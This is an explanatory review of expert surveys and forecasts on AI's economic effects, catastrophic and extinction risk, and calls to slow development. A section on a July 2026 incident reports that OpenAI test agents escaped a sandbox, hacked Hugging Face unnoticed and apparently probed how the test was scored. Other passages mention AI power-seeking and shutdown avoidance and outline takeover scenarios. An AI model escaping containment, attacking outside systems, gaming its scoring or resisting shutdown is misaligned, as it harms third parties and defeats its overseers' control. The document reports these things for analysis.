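Economists asked to assume rapid AI progress still disagreed about growth in the late 2020s, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent a year. Karger and colleagues split the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how capable AI will be. Cunningham had concluded the opposite in an earlier analysis, finding that forecasters disagree about how capable AI will be and not about its economic effects.

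The figures probably exaggerate the difference. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This has little effect, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. The rapid scenario causes a bigger problem because it has no upper limit. If one economist imagined AI that barely fits the description and another imagined superintelligence, they would seem to disagree about economics when they disagreed about AI. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, but the respondents' written reasons suggest that most had similar systems in mind.

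When economists explained why such capable AI would add so little to growth, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because in the rapid scenario the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. If AI that good is helping with most work and growth is still only 3.5 percent, bottlenecks must be limiting how much it adds. Karger and colleagues also raise the possibility that the survey's charts of past growth pulled people's answers toward historical rates.

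Other experts expect faster adoption. LEAP's experts forecast that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of work hours in 2030, while the public forecast 10 percent. The economists' overall forecast was also 10 percent, up from about 3 percent in 2024. An hour counts as assisted whether AI does nearly all the work or fixes one sentence, so even 18 percent might add little to output.

### How much do businesses use AI?

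Official US figures for business use of AI look low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Businesses' plans have been a good guide before. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 percent planned in early 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June.

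These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function, including marketing and accounting. A chart in programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) puts the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI at about 13 percent in September 2025 and 40.7 percent in October 2026. Because the question changed between those dates, AI use did not necessarily triple. But use has risen steadily in firms of every size since February 2026, and the new wording was in place for that whole period.

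Other surveys find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. The Census figure is low partly because it counts a café with three employees the same as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 18 percent of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers.

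The surveys agree more closely that most users do little with AI. Executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. Of the US firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. In a survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully built it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at work or at home at 62 percent in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users use AI every day.

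Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, in which people try AI long before organisations change around it. It is weaker evidence against their critics, who could also expect organisations to change slowly while AI still needs a person to supervise it. A better test would be whether firms adopt more autonomous AI faster than they adopted chatbots.

### More code, but not much more software

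Programming comes closest to a test of how fast better AI will change work, because AI is unusually good at writing code and programmers were early to adopt AI. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks can produce a gap like this. If coding takes up about 36 percent of the work of releasing software, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, releases rise by 30 percent. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about. On these numbers, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. The calculation is rough, because 180 percent is the top of a range and more code is not the same as faster coding. The small effect on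 downloads also suggests another limit, that people may not want much more software than they already have.

AI companies show a similar gap. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but METR estimated that the company was progressing only about twice as fast. A doubling is still much more than most businesses report. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

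National productivity figures may be starting to show an effect from AI. The economist Alex Imas wrote in early versions of his review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that gains in individual tasks had not yet reached the national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the US data, he concluded that the data showed signs of gains from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is more cautious and calls the evidence for whole economies early and mixed.

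### Has AI already taken jobs from young workers?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen started this argument in 2025, when they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19 percent, in an update whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". They argue that AI is affecting a particular group rather than the whole labor market.

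*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since updated to cover the period up to mid-2026) reaches a similar conclusion with different data, which are public and represent the whole United States. It estimates that employment of young workers in more exposed occupations fell by about 5 percent on average after generative AI arrived, with the largest falls in comparisons that end in 2026. These occupations were not already losing young workers before ChatGPT, so an older trend is less likely to explain the fall. But the study can't yet separate the effect of AI agents from other changes in early 2026.

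The best evidence against blaming AI comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers that was not linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, we would expect the fall to be larger at firms that use it. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found little sign in US job advertisements that demand had fallen specifically for AI-exposed work, though hiring had slowed in general.

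These findings could all be true if firms stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they already used it. They could also be true if higher interest rates or earlier overhiring hit the same occupations. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be data that connect each firm's use of AI to its hiring, and Bonney and colleagues have some for the United States. Only 2 percent of firms that use AI reported cutting jobs because of it, but firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have shrinking workforces. Firms in trouble may also turn to AI to save money, so this link doesn't show that AI caused the job losses.

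## How dangerous do experts think advanced AI will be?

Besides job losses, experts worry about false information, governments or companies gaining too much power, people using AI to make weapons, and AI systems that nobody can control. They disagree most about how bad things could get. When AI Impacts asks researchers how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, the answers range from 0 to 100 percent.

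### Which harms worry them most

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked the researchers in ESPAI how concerned they were about various things AI might do over the next thirty years. The top concern was that AI will make it easier to spread false information, for example through deepfakes. Portfolio.hu reports that 83 percent saw this as reason for substantial or extreme concern. Far fewer, 46 percent, said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals, the danger behind most predictions of extinction.

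But concern depends on how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. Deepfakes are already common, so researchers can worry about them without expecting AI to improve. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity could still think false information is the more pressing problem this year. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, but that figure leaves out anyone who considered it a secondary concern.

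In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks by how much harm each would do in the next five years. They ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This study had three rounds, held in late 2025.

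The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power, and false information. They put the chance of catastrophic results by late 2030 at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition. The figure was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

| Harm | ESPAI 2024: share with substantial or extreme concern | Delphi study: harm by late 2030 |
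|---|---|---|
| False information | 83% for easier spreading, 77% for large-scale manipulation of opinion | Among the five most severe |
| Concentrated power | About 70% for authoritarian control of populations | Among the five most severe |
| Misuse for weapons | About 70% for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses | Among the five most severe |
| Inequality and unemployment | About 70% for worsening inequality | Over 10% chance of catastrophe, even with new safeguards |
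| Loss of control | 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals | No separate figure here; partly covered by dangerous capabilities (21.5% chance of catastrophe) |

Loss of control looks like a lesser worry in ESPAI and a leading one in the Delphi study, but the two surveys asked about different things. The Delphi study's "dangerous capabilities" category covers any AI that is good at deception, weapons design, hacking or copying itself, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, from AI with the wrong goals or from an accident. Saeri and colleagues accept that this overlaps with their category for weapons. Most researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 also saw the major risks in how people might use AI, Playtech reports. But 30 percent of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI will be a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8 percent found it not at all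 plausible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives experts' forecasts for some of these harms, collected in LEAP's ninth wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts also expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

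### What the Delphi study counts as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the study's main result as a 20 percent chance that, within five years, AI will be able to make dangerous weapons or will do harm "that could kill millions". This goes further than the study, because Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like privacy or democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack but no deaths could therefore have predicted a catastrophe.

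The thresholds for deaths and money are equivalent only if one death equals $100,000 in losses, far less than governments usually spend to save a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

The experts also assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI. When they assumed pragmatic safeguards instead, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives the figure for inequality and unemployment with these safeguards as 11 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-management frameworks classify a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". But Saeri and colleagues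 use 10 percent only as a convenient threshold for comparison, and small changes to their definitions could move some risks across it.

The 18 risks clearly aren't independent, since a single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition at once. Their probabilities therefore can't be combined as if they were independent. If they could, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from each risk would mean an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

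LEAP asked for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies about a 15 percent chance of one by then. That is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone, although 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The Delphi experts may have been thinking mostly of financial and political harm, and their figures are averages, which a few very worried people can raise. Whatever the reason, the Delphi study is poor evidence that experts see a one-in-five chance of a million deaths.

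### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most quoted p(doom) figure comes from an ESPAI question about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2024 round, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The blogger Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1 and 25 percent.

Five people who answered 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent would produce almost exactly these figures. Two of them would think the danger is tiny or absent, and one would think catastrophe is more likely than not. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

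The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent a little over a year later, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when many choose 5 or 10 percent, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in the 2023 round gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51 percent did so across all three wordings of the question. Researchers have probably become somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

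Many pessimists are also uncertain. Of the researchers who thought in 2023 that bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about extinction by 2100. Specialists put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *#200*, an interview with Ezra Karger. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3 percent for extinction from AI. This must be the specialists' estimate, because it is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for all causes together.

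In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

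### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent "within the next decade", CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. In a follow-up post, he said that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*.

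Others supported the warning without giving their own estimate. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

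The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of this could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Other critics think that leading AI companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt, and a resignation that accuses both companies of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to advertise them. A bigger problem is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to choose a job in AI safety. Their statements show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not what share of the companies' staff agrees.

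### Comparing the estimates

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These figures cover only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which would be over 800 million people at today's population. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei's far higher estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

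| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI, December 2024) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean about 18%, quartiles 1% and 25% |
| Specialists (2022 tournament) | Extinction from AI | This century | Roughly 3% |
| Experts (LEAP, May to June 2026) | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
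| 50 Nordic experts (November 2026) | Extinction or comparable loss of control | Before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some gave no figure |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (September 2026) | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Extinction | Next few decades | 25% |

ESPAI's median of 10 percent is about 33 times LEAP's 0.3 percent, mostly because ESPAI's question has no deadline and LEAP's figure is for a date before 2100. LEAP's figure for 2100 is 5 percent, half of ESPAI's median.

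The two surveys also ask about different outcomes, and the differences partly cancel out. LEAP counts a disaster that kills a billion people but from which the survivors could recover, which ESPAI's question would probably exclude. ESPAI also counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose all power to AI, which LEAP would leave out. If many researchers have this loss of power in mind, the two groups may be roughly equally worried.

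Hubinger gives a worse outcome, in a shorter period, at least five times the probability that LEAP's experts give theirs, so their disagreement is larger than the difference between the two numbers. Expecting faster progress doesn't fully explain it. Even when LEAP's experts assumed that AI would match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, they put the chance of a catastrophe at only 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Hubinger may be imagining AI far beyond that level, but he must also be less confident that people can control it.

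LEAP's experts still think the risk depends heavily on the pace of progress. If AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Their estimates for rapid progress are about twelve times as high for 2030 and about five times as high for the later dates. They also expect rapid progress to raise AI's share of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century, which includes dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert puts that share at about 30 percent if progress is slow and 67 percent if it is rapid.

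### Why some estimates are high

The argument for a high estimate begins with AI that is much more capable than people in the ways that matter, though not necessarily in every way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI "just needs to surpass enough" human abilities to become very useful or very dangerous.

Next, this AI would have to pursue goals that conflict with people's. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Even an AI with a harmless goal could have a reason to stop people from interfering, because money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* mentions research in which AI systems have shown tendencies to seek power, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

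The AI would then need the means to do harm. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, argues that people are giving AI those means by letting it make more and more decisions, including in war. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it might not need a person if it could use an automated biology laboratory. He thinks the most likely outcome is that every human dies, according to Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, a Bulgarian news report.

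Finally, nobody would stop development in time. Coxon says Anthropic understands the stakes but believes it has to build advanced AI first because no other company will act responsibly. If every leading company reasons this way, they could all continue even though they fear the result.

### Why others are low

People who give low estimates reject different parts of this argument. Klainerman doubts its first step because he expects major improvements in AI to keep depending on people's ideas. He calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, doesn't expect AI to keep improving as quickly as it has. He calls the risk to humanity low but says he can't rule it out, according to Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*.

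Others doubt that AI would have the means to cause a disaster. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a virus to building Lego without instructions, since having all the pieces isn't enough to assemble them. Producing and distributing a virus would be difficult even with a deadly design. Some optimists add that AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, which would give governments a chance to step in. This is a good argument against expecting a disaster in the next few years, but it gets weaker as companies automate laboratories and factories.

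Optimists most often argue that people will adapt. They point to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, where people fixed problems as they appeared and the predicted disasters didn't happen. Some LEAP forecasters similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. However, people can only look back on disasters they survived, so that record is weak evidence about a disaster they couldn't recover from. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt.

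A low estimate of the risk may also depend on forecasters expecting governments to restrict dangerous AI, as one of Hanania's readers pointed out. LEAP's median expert sees an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Another reader noted that the estimates also count futures in which AI never becomes superhuman. Someone who gives AI a 40 percent chance of becoming superhuman and puts the overall risk of extinction at 10 percent must think the risk is 25 percent if superhuman AI arrives, assuming that weaker AI couldn't cause extinction.

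Modest disagreements about each part of the argument can produce huge disagreements about the conclusion. Suppose AI causes human extinction only if four things happen: people build superhuman AI this century, its goals conflict with human survival, people fail to stop it, and it is able to kill everyone. Someone who gives each a 67 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, gets 20 percent overall, while someone who gives each 19 percent gets about 0.13 percent.

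Those totals are close to the estimates of two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to debate the risk by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group estimated a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe and the sceptical group 0.12 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can mislead, though, because listing more steps makes any outcome look less likely, and because AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways.

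### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what it believed was an isolated environment. The AI agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without the researchers' knowledge. Hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to a Greek report on Insider.gr based on Bloomberg's coverage. METR investigated in August and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own systems had also carried out hacks.

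People who were already worried saw this as a real example of two things they had predicted. AI agents broke out of their limits and attacked an outside company while pursuing an ordinary goal, and their developer didn't notice in time. Coxon calls the incident a warning shot.

People who were less worried can answer that the attack came out of a test of how far AI would go to solve a problem, and that companies find such behaviour through tests like this. People eventually discovered the attack and OpenAI paused some of its training, which fits the optimists' view that developers fix problems as they appear. Heintz concluded from the debate that outside experts have too little insight into these systems, and he wants more independent evaluation.

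The incident is strong evidence that current safeguards can fail. It weakens low estimates of the danger that depend on companies watching their AI closely, because OpenAI's researchers missed the attack while running the test. But it is much weaker evidence about whether more capable AI would try to take power from people, or could kill them if it did. The agents could have behaved this way without any lasting goal of their own.

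LEAP's ninth wave closed in June, and ESPAI's latest answers are from 2024, so neither survey shows whether the incident changed experts' minds. In August, Anthropic still assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its automated research as low, but said it was less confident of this than before.

### Is there any method behind the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody should base policy on any of these probabilities. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, available on Normal Tech, they ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to someone who doubts it.

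One way to estimate a risk is to use past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction from AI has no reference class because nothing like it has happened. We can't infer from past animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

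*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) had already looked for reference classes, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how it combines them, its estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. This nearly 1,700-fold range mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the answer depends on which comparisons a forecaster chooses.

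Another way to estimate a risk is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the laws of motion well, even though no asteroid has ever hit a modern city. No such theory describes how a superintelligent AI would behave or how governments would respond to it.

That leaves the judgment of people who forecast well, but their records can't include a correct forecast of extinction, since nobody would be around to score it. Judgments about tiny probabilities can also be very unstable. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, changing the phrasing moved the median estimate of existential risk from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

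Even agreement between forecasters may mean little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's question. They put the risk at about 10 percent, the same as the median researcher. But language models learn from text written by people, including news articles about p(doom), so they may be repeating a familiar number.

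Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no validated method produces these figures. There is no good reason to prefer 10 percent to 5 or 15, and a government would be wrong to treat 10 percent as a measurement. It would also be wrong to treat a very low figure as one, and the lack of a method gives us no reason to think that the danger is small.

### Can governments do without a number?

The usual reply is that someone who refuses to give a probability still has to decide what to do, and the decision implies one. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life. The measure is worth its price if it saves at least 100,000 lives on average. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would save that many if the risk of extinction is at least about 1 in 8,300. A government that accepts the other figures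 but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same kind of reasoning. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average.

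This reply is somewhat persuasive, because many decisions don't need a precise figure. In the example, the government only has to know whether the risk is above 1 in 8,300, and nearly all of Freitas Groff's range is above that. One of Hanania's readers likewise says that 2 percent and 17 percent chances of extinction call for very similar policies.

But the example also depends on the guess that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth. If it cut the risk by a thousandth, it would be worth its price only if the risk were above 1.2 percent, which is in the middle of the range experts disagree over. Nobody has a validated method for estimating how well a safety measure would work, either. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. A calculation based on two guesses is a poor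 explanation for making someone's business illegal. The reply is therefore more convincing for research and testing, which mostly cost money, than for bans.

### Forecasting smaller harms first

The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times, asks whether trading p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. He sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of life or money, because people can observe these and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

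In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models as forecasters. It takes the median answer of four leading models and updates it regularly. Some questions are about whether AI incidents, hacking or epidemics will cause a set level of harm, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Others are about the same kind of catastrophe as LEAP's, the death of at least 10 percent of humanity.

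At launch, the models' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The last two are more than twice the figures from LEAP's experts. The models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The institute trusts the models' forecasts partly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. But that benchmark can't test forecasts of extinction any better than a human forecaster's record can.

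LEAP is useful because it includes forecasts of smaller harms. Within a few years, researchers can start to check its forecast of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such events happen much sooner than forecasters expected, there would be good reason to distrust their low estimates for larger disasters, but if none has happened by 2040, their high estimates would look less credible.

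However, small and large disasters are only loosely linked. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from a cyberattack or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. A count of such events would be a good guide to the risk of a larger accident of the same kind, but a much poorer guide to the risk Hubinger fears from a superintelligent AI, because a system clever enough to overpower humanity might cause no smaller disasters first.

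## Should AI development be slowed?

AI researchers who expect fast progress don't agree on whether they want it. In ESPAI, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio.hu reports the 2024 results, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the answers of the 675 people who responded to the question in 2023.

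| Preferred pace | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 34% |
| (of which "much slower") | (4.8%) | (9%) |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The share who preferred slower progress barely changed, but more of them wanted it much slower. If about as many people answered in 2024 as in 2023, that increase is probably too large to be due to chance, though chance could explain the four-point fall in the share who preferred faster progress.

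Respondents had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". This assumption removes the most common objection to slowing down, that rivals wouldn't do the same. The answers show what pace researchers would choose for everyone, not whether they would want their own country or company to slow down alone.

"Current speed" also meant the speed of December 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so someone who still prefers the pace of 2024 might now favour a slowdown.

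Researchers agree much more about safety research than about whether to slow AI development. In 2024, 72 percent wanted more safety research, up slightly from the figure of about 70 percent that DailyAI gives for 2023. Only 34 percent preferred slower progress, so at least about half of those who wanted more safety research must have been content with the current pace or a faster one.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. About four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent supported it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Someone can oppose the fastest possible development without wanting a slowdown, and many people who like the current speed presumably would.

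The most recent poll, which Cybernews ran online with 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, found more support for slowing down. According to Alliancy, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, therefore writes that more than half favour slowing or stopping. But even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be under half. The poll also came a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and it asked about the most powerful models, while ESPAI asked about AI in general. Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2024, but these two polls can't show by how much.

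The American public is more cautious than the researchers in any of these surveys. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent wanted it to go faster, the Russian news agency Interfax reports. Support for a pause depends on what people think they would give up. Politico asked adults in six countries to choose between a pause to reduce the risks and further development for "significant benefits", and between 45 and 51 percent chose the pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

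### What foreign policy experts expect

*AI and the Next Global Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations survey of July 2026, is sometimes useful in this debate, but it doesn't measure support for a slowdown. It asks what the world will look like in 2035 and has no question on whether AI development should be slower.

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents were members of CFR or of a network of foreign policy institutes that it runs. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were at least 65 years old. About 39 percent considered themselves familiar with the technical side of AI, and 73 percent with international relations.

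Respondents agreed most about governments. Over 80 percent expected the world of 2035 to be closer to competing national rules than to common, enforced rules, and the median score was 29 on a scale where 100 means full coherence. Three-quarters expected companies and other nonstate groups to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought AI companies would gain the most. They also thought that using AI in military systems makes war between great powers more likely.

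The experts disagreed about how many groups will be able to build the most advanced AI. This matters a great deal for a slowdown because inspectors could plausibly monitor two or three developers, but hardly dozens in as many countries. Forty-six percent of the experts expected few groups and 54 percent expected many, with only 10 percent giving a score near the middle. CFR thinks the first group expects better AI to keep requiring more computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make it cheap to build.

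There was a slight majority for "many" developers only because of the oldest respondents. Just 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected a few, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Among all respondents under 65, about 57 percent expected a few.

Survey respondents said how much each of seven events would change their estimates if it happened within three years. Over 70 percent said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. CFR's summary says that they called an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but respondents weren't asked which event was most likely to trigger change. Just as many said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is unsurprising because a binding treaty is itself more coherent governance. Respondents most often said that an agreement between the United States and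 China might bring about such a treaty.

The questionnaire also asked how likely it is that a treaty with inspections, like those for nuclear materials, will exist by 2035. Brandt and Segal don't include the answers in their written results, though these would have been the most useful for judging whether a slowdown could work.

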